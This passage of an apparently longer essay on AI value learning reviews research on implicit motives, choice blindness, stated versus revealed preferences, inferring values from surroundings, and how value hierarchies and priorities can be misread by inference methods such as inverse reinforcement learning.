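People who answer "true" or "false" to "I would like to be a judge", an item from a standard questionnaire, are describing themselves in general, whereas people who write a story about a ship's captain are responding to a particular scene. The questionnaire item also concerns formal authority, which some of the scoring systems for stories ignore. The two tests might therefore give different results even if people knew their own motives perfectly.

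Schultheiss and colleagues designed a questionnaire that avoided these differences and gave it to 190 students. The students first wrote stories about eight pictures. Later in the session they saw the pictures again, imagined being one of the people in each, and answered 14 true-or-false items about what they would think, feel or try to do. The items matched the scoring categories for the stories. For example, a character who tries to impress others counts towards power, so one item was "I would try to impress other people."

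The two tests still correlated at only 0.18 for power, 0.11 for achievement and 0.12 for affiliation. Only the correlation for power was statistically significant, and a test of all three motives together found no significant overlap. Students who remembered their stories could easily have given matching answers, so this is strong evidence that differences in method don't explain the whole gap.

Random error in the tests also lowers correlations, and critics have long complained that story tests are unreliable. But error would have to be extreme to produce correlations this low by itself. If the story test had a reliability of only 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the questionnaire 0.8, the two tests would still show a correlation of about 0.63 if people knew their motives perfectly.

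Kihlstrom (2019), in *The motivational unconscious*, accepts that the measures diverge but doubts that this shows the motives are unconscious. People may know that they enjoy power but prefer not to tell a researcher. In that case, the stories would reveal motives that people conceal rather than motives they are unaware of. Kihlstrom also points out that the matched questionnaire had little in common with the standard one, which leaves three measures of supposedly the same motives that barely agree. The two questionnaires did share more variance with each other (15%) than the matched one shared with the stories (6%).

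Different tests of implicit motives also give inconsistent results. In a 2015 comparison that Kihlstrom cites, three such tests correlated hardly better with one another than with questionnaires. If all three measured the same hidden motives, their scores should correlate much more strongly. Kihlstrom judges unconscious motivation "not yet proven", which seems fair. Questionnaires probably miss something that affects behaviour, but a high score on a picture-story test is weak evidence of what any particular person wants.

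### Explaining choices one did not make

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their behaviour and offer a plausible explanation instead. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no.

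Ben Newell and David Shanks, who reviewed such research in 2014, objected that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. A shopper who examines the stockings from left to right, and switches whenever the new pair seems at least as good as the best so far, will often choose the last pair and can truthfully say that she judged by quality.

Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right that position influenced the shoppers, there is no reason to think the shoppers cared about it, so the study does not reveal a hidden value. A machine that treated every unreported influence as a value would conclude, without good reason, that people want stockings from the right-hand end of the table.

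In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in about 13% of these trials, and the figure was no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. Some participants justified their "choice" with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

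Later work suggests that people know more about their choices than they report when asked a quick question. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interview that helped participants recall, step by step, how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after the interview, compared with 33% without it. The choices also mattered little to participants. Someone with no strong preference between two strangers has little reason to remember which one they picked, but would surely notice if they bought one house and were given another.

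These experiments therefore cast more doubt on people's explanations of single, minor choices than on their reports of what matters to them. They are still a problem for a machine that tries to identify mistakes by asking people why they acted as they did, because a fluent and sincere answer is not evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

### What people say they want and what they do

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. Online platforms mostly rely on revealed preferences, assuming that people spend time on what they value. Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model shows how this can go wrong even when a platform's operators sincerely want to benefit its users.

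Kleinberg and colleagues call content "moreish" when *p*, the chance that the impulsive system 1 carries the user on to the next item, is high. Suppose a platform gradually makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. With *q*, the chance that the reflective system 2 still wants more, at 0.9, and with wanted items again worth 3 and every item costing time worth 1, the results are:

| *p* | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
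|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 20 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 items | 1 |
| 0.96 | The user stays away | 0 |

Sessions nearly triple in length while the benefit almost disappears. Users rely on System 2 to decide whether to open the app at all, and they quit once they expect a visit to do more harm than good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a platform which maximises session length in this situation will lengthen sessions to exactly the point where the user's benefit reaches zero.

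Making content more moreish is not always harmful, because moreish items may also be better. If the value of a wanted item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the user benefits most when *p* is about 0.68. The benefit rises with session length up to that point and falls beyond it, and the platform cannot tell from session lengths alone which side it is on.

The user's decision to stay away is more informative. Someone who deletes an app after using it for three hours a day probably did not want to spend all of those hours on it. Like the smoker who is willing to pay for the removal of cigarettes, this person chooses before the temptation arises.

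Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. Participants then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not interacted with them any more than with unreliable ones.

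In follow-up interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for a fictional user. On average, their feeds resembled a popularity ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. One recalled once being shown a lot of similar content after liking a single conspiracy post.

The study cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues chose people who had one, and their final sample was only 20. They also defined the gap broadly, counting anyone who interacted with unreliable news and then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. This could presumably include a person who reacted to a false story in anger. The feeds were also for a fictional student, so participants' choices may be closer to their idea of a good citizen than to anything they want for themselves.

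### Values in people's messages

Private messages avoid some of these problems, since people usually write them without thinking about their values. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a program that infers values from chat histories. Eighteen participants supplied 79 logs of chats with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups. For each conversation, a language model rated how strongly the participant expressed each of ten values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including achievement, security and benevolence. The program then combined the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship.

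To check that the profiles contained real information, Koo and colleagues used them to guess which relationship a new conversation came from. The guesses were right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Before seeing their profiles, participants answered questions such as whether they expressed the value of achievement more with one person than with another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the program about which person it was in 71.2% of cases.

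This result is modest, given that the questions concerned the largest differences the program had found. Some of its mistakes came from taking jokes literally. It gave one participant a low rating for universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for all people, because of a joke he had made to his mother. It also mistook a running joke about *The Exorcist* in another participant's chat for threatening religious language. Koo and colleagues used a fairly small model and expect larger ones to interpret such nuances better.

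Some participants thought the program had shown them something new. One was surprised by her high rating for self-direction in messages to her boss, until she reread them and realised how much freedom he gave her. Another found that some profiles contradicted his earlier answers, but decided after reading the evidence that he could not dispute them. Choice blindness is a reason to be careful with such reactions, since people who can justify choosing a face they rejected may also find reasons to accept a mistaken profile. The 71.2% agreement avoids this problem because participants gave their answers before they saw the results.

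Agreement with self-reports, however, can only confirm what people already know about themselves. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that when the program finds a small difference the participant has not noticed, the difference may be real or the program may have fitted noise, and the participant cannot say which. This problem applies to every value that people cannot report. A better test would be to predict new behaviour. If a program correctly infers that someone cares more about security than they realise, that person should turn down risky jobs more often than their own account would suggest.

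### Four explanations for a mismatch

Suppose Priya says that having influence does not matter to her, but she ends up running every committee she joins. Assuming that she has no false beliefs about what committees involve, there are at least four explanations:

| Explanation | What is happening | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | She cares about influence without knowing it | She seeks influence in new settings, even when nobody asks her to, and is less content without it |
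| Lapse | She would rather not, but agrees on the spot | She refuses when she has a week to think, and arranges not to be asked |
| False report | She knows she likes influence but is embarrassed to say so | Her answer changes when it is anonymous, or when she trusts the listener |
| No settled value | She has no lasting attitude to influence | Her answers and choices both shift with wording, mood or company, without a stable pattern |

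The right response depends on the explanation. If Priya has a hidden value, a machine might suggest roles she would enjoy. If she keeps giving in to pressure, it should help her say no. If she is only embarrassed, it could support her ambitions without announcing them. If she has no settled attitude, the machine has nothing definite to infer.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and existing studies rarely separate them. Köllner and Schultheiss expected the link between stories and questionnaires to be weakest for the power motive, because people may not like to admit that they want power. They found this, but the result could mean either that people deny a desire they know they have or that they are unaware of it. The margins of error for the three motives also overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

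More data would help with much of this. All the evidence in the table is something Priya would do or say under particular conditions, so a machine that knew her complete policy would have all of it. It could find out what she would say anonymously, or how she would choose after a week's thought. This is an advantage over any human observer, and it makes false reports in particular much easier to detect.

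Hidden values and lapses are the hardest explanations to tell apart. The usual signs of a lapse are regret and a different choice after reflection. But when people reflect, they may rely on the same beliefs about themselves that leave out their implicit motives. If Priya thinks of herself as modest, she may regret taking charge precisely because she enjoyed it. A machine that always relied on her reflective judgement would classify every motive she disapproves of as a lapse. The two-system model does this because it assumes that only system 2's preferences are the user's own.

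Priya's well-being offers some independent evidence. Rawolle and colleagues cite several studies in which people whose implicit motives matched their self-attributed motives or goals were better off. If she deliberately took on a leading role for six months and was happier, that would support the idea that influence matters to her. It would not show that she endorses a superintelligence serving that motive. She might learn that power makes her happy and still prefer to be someone who does without it. Deciding whether that preference should prevail requires a normative assumption that her complete policy does not supply.

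### Reading values from a home or a city

Some values go unreported because they are too obvious to mention. Hardly anyone tells a cleaning robot not to break a vase. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed that a robot could infer such values from how people have already arranged their surroundings. If a vase stands intact on the shortest route across a room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it.

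Their method considers everything that could have happened before the robot arrived. For each possible reward function, it calculates how likely a noisily rational person would have been to leave the room in its present state:

P(present state | reward) = the sum of P(history | reward) over all histories that end in this state

Suppose someone who does not care about the vase would break it on half of their trips across the room, while someone who does care would break it on 1% of them. After two trips, the chance that the vase is still intact is 25% in the first case and 98% in the second. A robot that initially considered both cases equally likely, and then found the vase intact, would be about 80% sure that the person cares. If the vase were still intact after ten trips, the robot would be 99.9% sure, even though it had never seen anyone cross the room.

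The method can also reveal goals. In another of their simulations, a robot with no instructions found apples already in a basket and inferred that the person wanted apples collected. A city contains similar evidence. An old tree in the middle of a widened road suggests that people went to some trouble to keep it, even if no living resident would think to mention it.

The simulations were small, with one person, a list of relevant features and complete knowledge of how each action changes the room. Real surroundings have a more complicated history. A home contains the results of lapses as well as values, and a full ashtray looks much the same whether the smoker is content or longs to quit. Tenants may live with a carpet that only the landlord likes. In a city, thousands of people can together produce something none of them wants. For example, they can cause a traffic jam because each is better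 off driving as long as the others do. A machine that treated the city as the work of one roughly rational person might conclude that the residents like exhaust fumes or at least do not mind them.

The method also works only if people could have changed what the machine observes. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a room where the vase stood far from any route the person would take. The vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about its value. In the same way, a superintelligence using this method would learn nothing about the value of things people have never been able to damage, and it could damage many of those things itself.

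## Inferring how a person's values are ordered

A robot that finds a vase intact can conclude that its owner cares about it, but not why. She may plan to sell it, in which case its price in cash would do just as well, or it may have belonged to her grandmother, in which case even a perfect copy would not replace it. The intact vase also doesn't show how much she would give up to save it. Both the reason and the amount are part of her value hierarchy, and a machine that gets these wrong can serve her badly even if it has a complete list of what she cares about.

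### Means, priorities and plans

Researchers use the word "hierarchy" for several different things, and an observer can misread each of them in its own way:

| | What it orders | How it can be hidden from Miriam | What an observer may get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and ends | She wants the vaccine in order to avoid the flu | She is mistaken about which end she is pursuing | Helps her towards an end she doesn't have |
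| Ranking | Her sister's wedding comes before her clinic appointment | She has never had to choose between the two | Gives up the value she cares about more |
| Plan | Getting to the clinic consists of steps such as driving to work and turning left | She follows a routine without considering alternatives | Takes the routine for a preference |

The first two rows are both parts of a value hierarchy, while the last is an order among actions.

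The *Rokeach Values Survey*, a questionnaire by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, lists terminal values (ends) on one page and instrumental values (means) on another. Respondents tick the five values on each page that matter most to them and rank those five. Because they complete the pages separately, their answers show which values they rank highly, but not which means they connect with which end.

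### Inferring one value from another

Most value learning infers values from actions. De Font-Reaulx argues that a machine could also infer values from other values, and that this would do much to solve the value generalization problem. He thinks statistics about other people won't solve it, partly because much of what someone cares about depends on their personal circumstances. But given a person's basic values and their beliefs about how the world works, a machine can calculate what they would think of an outcome they have never encountered.

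His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is:

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ)

Here r(*o*) is what the person values in *o* for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes, by the person's own estimate, to some other outcome *x* that they care about:

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*)P(*x* | *o*) + V(not *x*)P(not *x* | *o*)] − [V(*x*)P(*x* | not *o*) + V(not *x*)P(not *x* | not *o*)]

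The first bracket is the value the person expects if *o* happens, and the second is the value they expect if it doesn't.

When vaccination cut Miriam's risk of flu from 10% to 4%, it was worth 6 to her. Suppose that in a worse winter she believes it cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. Flu is still worth −100 to her and staying well 0, so she expects −100 × 0.05 = −5 with the vaccine and −100 × 0.20 = −20 without it. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, r(*o*) is 0 and the vaccine is worth the difference, 15. The vaccine is now worth more than twice as much to her because her beliefs about the risk have changed, even though she dislikes flu no more than before.

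The probabilities have to describe what vaccination would cause. Careful people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to avoid infection in other ways, so learning that someone is vaccinated can lower an estimate of their risk by more than the vaccine lowers the risk itself. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what would follow if someone stepped in and made *o* happen, leaving its usual causes as they were. The sum should include only the outcomes that *o* affects directly. If the −100 for flu already covers the work Miriam would miss, a separate term for missed work would count that loss twice.

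If flu disappears, her risk is zero with or without the vaccine, so the vaccine is worth nothing to her. A system that had recorded the 15 as a reward for vaccination itself would still keep taking her to the clinic. A system that had correctly inferred why she wanted the vaccine could also assess a new nasal spray that cut the risk from 20% to 2%. Even if she had never heard of the spray, the system could work out that it would be worth 18 to her once she believed it worked.

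De Font-Reaulx blames this kind of error on representing people's values with a single utility function. Such a function can assign 15 to vaccination and −100 to flu, but it cannot represent that Miriam wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu. This is a fair criticism of how researchers often use IRL, but less so of the mathematics, since an IRL system could attach the reward to avoiding flu. However, Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in one environment isn't enough to distinguish immediate rewards from later ones. De Font-Reaulx's proposal helps if the observer can add background knowledge, such as that hardly anyone enjoys an injection.

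An observer can use the same reasoning to infer how much a person values an end from how much they value a means to it. If Miriam would give up at most 15 for the vaccine, and believes it lowers her risk of flu by 15 percentage points, the observer can infer that flu is worth −100 to her. But this works only if protection from flu is all she wants from the vaccine.

### When people are wrong about their ends

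Suppose Miriam's colleagues can see who has been vaccinated, and think well of those who have. Miriam sincerely says that she gets vaccinated for her health, but she actually does it for her colleagues' approval. Research on implicit motives makes such cases plausible, though it doesn't show how common they are.

For simplicity, suppose that she cares only about health, with flu at −100, or only about approval, which is worth 15 to her. A third possibility is that she cares half as much about each, with flu at −50 and approval at 7.5. Vaccination at work has the same value in all three cases, so watching her get vaccinated there cannot show which is true. Other situations could:

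| What Miriam could do | Only health | Only approval | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get vaccinated at work | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Get vaccinated at work after flu has disappeared, while colleagues still expect it | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Get vaccinated where no colleague will hear of it | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Get vaccinated at work after colleagues have turned against it | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| Use the nasal spray at home, unseen | 18 | 0 | 9 |

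An observer would also need to know how much effort a person would make to get a private vaccination. If it is free and next door, she will go whether she cares only about health or about something else as well. If the effort of getting there counts as 10 against going, she will go only if health is her whole reason.

No single test can show how Miriam's values are ordered. She might skip the private clinic because she doubts its quality, which would reflect her beliefs rather than her values. She might go there because she has absorbed her colleagues' attitudes so deeply that she would feel their disapproval even if they never found out. The observer would have to vary separately how visible her choice is, how much it benefits her health and what her colleagues think. A machine with her complete policy could make all these comparisons, but it would still need normative assumptions to interpret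 them.

Asking her would not help much, since she would say "health" in every case. A machine that believed her might arrange for a nurse to vaccinate her at home, which would give her all the protection she said she wanted but remove the approval that had motivated her. It might also infer that she wanted an air filter, the nasal spray and fewer crowded lunches with her colleagues. An error about what she ultimately wants can distort the value of everything the machine derives from it, whereas an error about one of her means usually leads to a few bad predictions.

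This doesn't refute de Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer further values only from those the observer already has right, but it makes that condition harder to meet than it looks. Many of the ends a machine would start from are ones that people report, and the machine can derive hundreds of conclusions from a sincere but mistaken report without meeting a contradiction.

### Rankings that nothing has tested

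A machine that knows all of a person's values still has to know which one gives way when two conflict. This ranking is central to the theory of Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose list of ten values Koo and colleagues applied to people's chats. In *Understanding values* (2022), Schwartz writes that most actions affect more than one value and that trade-offs between competing values guide what people do. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) applies the same idea to whole cultures, which can differ, for example, in whether they value achievement or justice more.

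Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values influencing everyday decisions, and that they become aware of their values when an action would serve one and harm another. If so, someone whose values have never conflicted may not know how they rank them.

Tomas, for example, belongs to a running club. Every session gives him one unit of exercise and one of company. He can go once, twice or three times a week, which gives him (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3), and he always goes three times. Suppose he gives exercise a weight of 0.9 and company 0.1. Three sessions are then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3. With the weights reversed, they are also worth 3. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same total, so an observer couldn't tell from years of his attendance which he cares about more.

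One week he has to choose between two runs alone, which score (2, 0), and one session with the club, which scores (1, 1):

| Weight on exercise | Weight on company | Two runs alone (2, 0) | One club session (1, 1) | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 | Runs alone |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | Club session |

If Tomas runs alone, his weight on exercise must be at least 0.5, since two units of exercise are worth at least as much to him as one unit of each. The weight could still be 0.6 or 0.9. A choice between one run alone, (1, 0), and three evenings in the pub with the club, (0, 3), would narrow the range further, because he would run only if the weight were at least 0.75. As with Amin and Singh's gambles, an observer who can choose what to offer can find the weight to any precision, provided that Tomas chooses consistently.

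A simulation confirms that this is more than a curiosity. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments. Each driver gave particular weights to low fuel use, comfort and speed. An algorithm that had the list of values in advance tried to infer the weights from the routes. For one driver, it found weights that reproduced the driver's choice of route exactly, apart from ties, but were clearly wrong:

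| | Fuel use | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inferred weight | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The driver did not care about fuel at all. But faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so the algorithm could explain some of the driver's concern for speed as concern for fuel. The error appeared when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of routes, including ones the driver would never choose. The inferred weights picked the right route in 95% of pairs, the lowest score among the ten drivers they tested.

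The algorithm did much better with simulated firefighters, recovering every weight to within about 0.002. The firefighters have two values that often conflict: professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, and saving as many lives as possible. Evacuating people from an intense fire, for example, saves lives at the expense of professionalism. These conflicts probably helped the algorithm, though the firefighters also chose with some randomness, which can reveal how strong a preference is when consistent choices like the drivers' could not.

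Ordinary life limits how much people can satisfy one value without also satisfying another. Tomas can't get ten units of exercise without spending a lot of time exercising, and he has always done that at the club, where he also gets company. A machine searching for better ways to serve his values would look for options that remove such limits. Suppose it develops a pill worth ten units of exercise, and Tomas would then have no reason to go running and would lose the club's company. If the machine had settled on a weight of 0.9 for exercise, it would value the pill at 9 and three club sessions at 3. If the true weight is 0.1, the pill is worth only 1 to Tomas. The machine's abilities have created an important choice, and nothing in his record shows how he would make it.

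The machine could reduce this risk by asking him first, or by offering one pill for a week and watching whether he missed the club. Either would be easy for exercise and company, but much harder for values that a person could have one without the other only after some large, irreversible change.

Knowledge of other people might also help. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found broad agreement around the world about which values matter most. Honesty and other values that concern the good of others rank high, while wealth and power rank low, and the rankings of 83% of their samples correlated at 0.80 or more with a common worldwide ranking. A machine could start from that ranking and adjust it for each person. But a sample's average can hide large differences between its members, and Schwartz and Bardi found little agreement about some values, including pleasure.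 The rankings also rely on what people say about themselves, so if people understate how much power matters to them, a machine that starts from these rankings will understate it too.

In a thesis, Hollen found that the values people ranked very high or very low kept their rank over time better than those in between. An observer can therefore be more confident that someone puts honesty first than that they put comfort seventh and excitement eighth. But the hardest conflicts to predict are often between values of similar rank.

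### Weights and strict priorities

A person's values can be ranked by weight or by strict priority, which theorists call lexicographic ordering. With weights, enough of a less important value can make up for a loss in a more important one. Under strict priority, no amount can, and the less important value matters only when the options are equal on the more important one.

In everyday language, it is easy to confuse giving a value more weight with giving it strict priority. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a driver considers speed twice as important as saving fuel. A route through the city scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for fuel, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver takes the motorway because its weighted total is higher (2 × −2.1 − 1.2 = −5.4, against 2 × −1.8 − 2.0 = −5.6 for the city), although the city route is faster. If speed had strict priority, they would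 drive through the city. The weights also depend on the units. If the observer measured fuel in units half as large, every fuel score would double and the weight on fuel would have to halve, even though the driver's priorities had not changed.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, point out that no single reward function can represent strict priority between two quantities that vary continuously. An IRL method that assumes a single reward function therefore excludes people with such priorities before any of their behaviour is observed. Their own method infers several reward functions in order of priority, and how large a difference in a higher one must be before it determines the choice regardless of the lower ones.

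They applied the method with priorities to the allocation of donated livers in the United States in 2019, using about 2.45 million comparisons between patients. They described each patient by need, based on how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and by benefit, the extra days the available liver would give them. Under a standard method with one reward function, a day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, so enough benefit could always outweigh need. Under the method with priorities, practically no difference in benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than about 65 days.

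Suppose one patient would die 100 days sooner than another without a liver transplant, but the second would gain 200 more days from one. The single reward function favours the second patient, because it values 100 days of need the same as only about 160 days of benefit, while the model with priorities favours the first, who is in greater need. A machine allocating livers would save different people depending on which model it had learned.

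The model with priorities fits what is known about the procedure. The American system first offers a liver according to how ill patients are, and clinicians may then turn it down to wait for one that suits their patient better. The priority may therefore come from the order of these two administrative steps. It isn't clear that any doctor or patient believes that 65 days of need outweigh every possible benefit. In a separate simulation of cancer treatment, where the simulated experts did have strict priorities, the method predicted 92.4% of their preferences, compared with 89.1% for the standard method. So the method can detect priorities when they exist, but the difference was small enough that an observer using the standard method might not notice that it had missed them.

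A very heavy weight can be even harder to tell from strict priority. Suppose a doctor counts one day of need as much as 1,000 days of benefit. In any real hospital, this doctor would almost always choose as if need came strictly first. Now suppose a machine invents a treatment that would add 300 years, or about 110,000 days, to one patient's life, while another patient's need is greater by 100 days. The doctor would choose the new treatment, because the other patient's greater need counts for only 100,000 days of benefit. Under strict priority, the doctor would treat the patient with greater need instead.

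### Habits that look like preferences

People also organise their actions into plans. Someone crossing a city chooses between familiar methods, such as walking or taking a taxi, without comparing every possible sequence of steps. Cundy and Filan (2018) point out in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this person may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if it would be faster. An observer who assumes the person considered every option might conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

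Cundy and Filan modelled people as noisily rational, but allowed them to choose whole routines as well as single actions. The observer sees only the actions, so three steps north could be three separate decisions or part of a routine such as "drive to work". The algorithm therefore adds up the probabilities of every way the journey could be divided into decisions.

How behaviour is divided into decisions affects what can be inferred from it. Suppose a driver takes a four-step detour, and a noisily rational driver with the same tastes would take each step only 20% of the time. If each step is a separate decision, the detour has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which looks like strong evidence that the driver likes something on the way. If the detour is a single familiar routine that the driver chooses 20% of the time, it is much weaker evidence.

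One test used a simulated taxi driver on a grid of 25 squares. The driver lost one point for each move, except that entering up to five of the squares carried no penalty, perhaps because they had little traffic or because the driver liked them. The observer had to work out which squares these were. The driver knew some routes well and tended to use them even when they were not the shortest, like someone who finds an address by first driving to their office nearby.

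Ordinary Bayesian IRL, which ignores routines, gave the true answer a lower probability with each additional journey. The possible answers differed only in which squares were free, so this error meant inferring tastes that the driver did not have. In another test, the only information given about the driver's routines was that there were at most three and where they might lead. After five journeys, ordinary IRL gave the true answer a probability of less than 0.03, while the method that allowed for routines gave it 0.55.

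The advantage was smaller with real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan predicted which of two articles a player was heading for, the true target or a random one at the same distance. Allowing for routines raised the accuracy from 62% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The best model assumed that players knew how to reach about 150 articles, such as those on the United States and Europe. An earlier method using hand-chosen features of the articles still did better.

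The method would be difficult to extend to everyday life, because the number of ways to divide a journey into routines can grow exponentially and real people have far more routines than a taxi driver on a grid. Cundy and Filan suggest that a very good model of human behaviour might rule out most of them in advance, but this again raises the problem of how to get such a model.

Habits also complicate the test of Miriam's motives. If flu disappeared and she still went to the clinic the next winter, she might be seeking approval, but she might also have gone every November for twenty years without thinking about it. Reminding her that flu no longer exists would help to distinguish habit from a desire for approval, because she would probably stop going if it were habit but might find another reason to go if she wanted approval. Similarly, an observer can mention the bicycle to the taxi passenger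 and see whether they take it.

### Ends that serve no further end

De Font-Reaulx's formula derives the value of means from the value of ends, but it cannot derive every end from another. He quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. Such ends enter the formula through r(*o*), which the observer has to learn in some other way.

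The structure is therefore more useful the fewer such ends a person has. If a thousand things someone cares about all derive from twenty ends, a machine that knows those ends and the person's beliefs can calculate the rest, but if five hundred are ends in themselves, it has to learn each of those separately. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence from neuroscience that people calculate the value of an outcome from what they expect it to lead to. This supports the idea that values have this structure, but it doesn't show how many ends a person has.

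Some of his own examples look hard to derive, such as Liverpool scoring a goal, the proof of Fermat's last theorem and the preservation of the tiger. A fan may support Liverpool because her father did, but this explains how the attachment began, and she doesn't want the goal as a means to anything her father wanted. She could have found as much company and excitement among Everton supporters. A machine couldn't work out which team's goals she cares about from her health, friendships or beliefs, but it could by observing her for one afternoon as she watched football on television.

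His best evidence is that people predict strangers' attitudes so well, but much of that success comes from knowing what people usually want, such as to avoid a painful sting. The structure helps much less with Macron's cousin's attitude to the tiger. The cousin may want tigers to survive because he hopes to see one, because he thinks ecosystems need them, or for no further reason.

A machine can still infer what a person values as an end in itself. Someone who cares about tigers for their own sake may donate to a reserve, avoid products that destroy forests and sign a petition against poaching. Each choice has other possible explanations, but together they point to the same end. A machine that understands means and ends can combine them, while one that records each choice as a separate taste cannot. Understanding how means relate to ends therefore lets a machine infer more from a small amount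 of evidence, as long as the person has had some chance to act on the end.

De Font-Reaulx is also right that it should be easy to infer that people would dislike an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would damage so many things they are known to want. Inferring how much they would dislike it is harder. Suppose a machine could cure most diseases at a 1% risk of making tigers extinct. To decide on people's behalf, it would need to know how much they value the survival of tigers compared with their health, and few people have made a choice that would show this.

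The problem is worst when a change leaves the familiar ends unaffected. A machine could replace the last wild tigers with robots that looked and behaved the same and kept the ecosystem working, without harming anyone's health, income or holiday. Whether this would be a loss depends on whether people value living tigers for their own sake, but a model that explained their concern entirely by tourism and ecology would predict that they wouldn't mind.

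## Whether there is a settled set of values to find

Hardly anyone has had to decide whether a robot tiger would be as good as a living one. Some people may already hold an attitude that implies an answer, and a machine could in principle discover it. Others may work out an answer only when someone asks, and a different wording might lead them to a different answer. The methods described so far are meant to find out what a person already values, so they cannot succeed where the person has not formed a view.

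### Preferences that form when someone asks

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets such as this one:

| | Chance of winning | Amount won | Amount lost otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 73% of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

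Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the students approached the two tasks differently. When choosing, they gave a lot of weight to the chance of winning. When naming a price, they started from the amount they could win and did not lower it enough to allow for the risk. Random errors would have produced reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result but confirmed it.

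Suppose a student would buy or sell the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would choose the safe bet over the long shot. A trader can sell the student the long shot for $6, exchange it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $4. The student again holds neither bet, but is $2 poorer. A machine inferring which bet the student values more would get opposite answers from the student's choices and prices.

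In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that an answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

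In 2006 the same researchers found that a question can affect whether people see something as a benefit or a chore. They asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. When both groups learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group wanted to attend, compared with 8% of the second.

A machine with a student's complete policy could predict what the student would offer for the keyboard after seeing any number from 00 to 99, but it would still have to decide what the keyboard was worth to the student. It could use the average of the hundred offers, or the offer the student would make without seeing a number. But something else might influence that last offer, such as a price tag the student saw that morning. Choosing between these figures requires a normative assumption.

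### How much is settled

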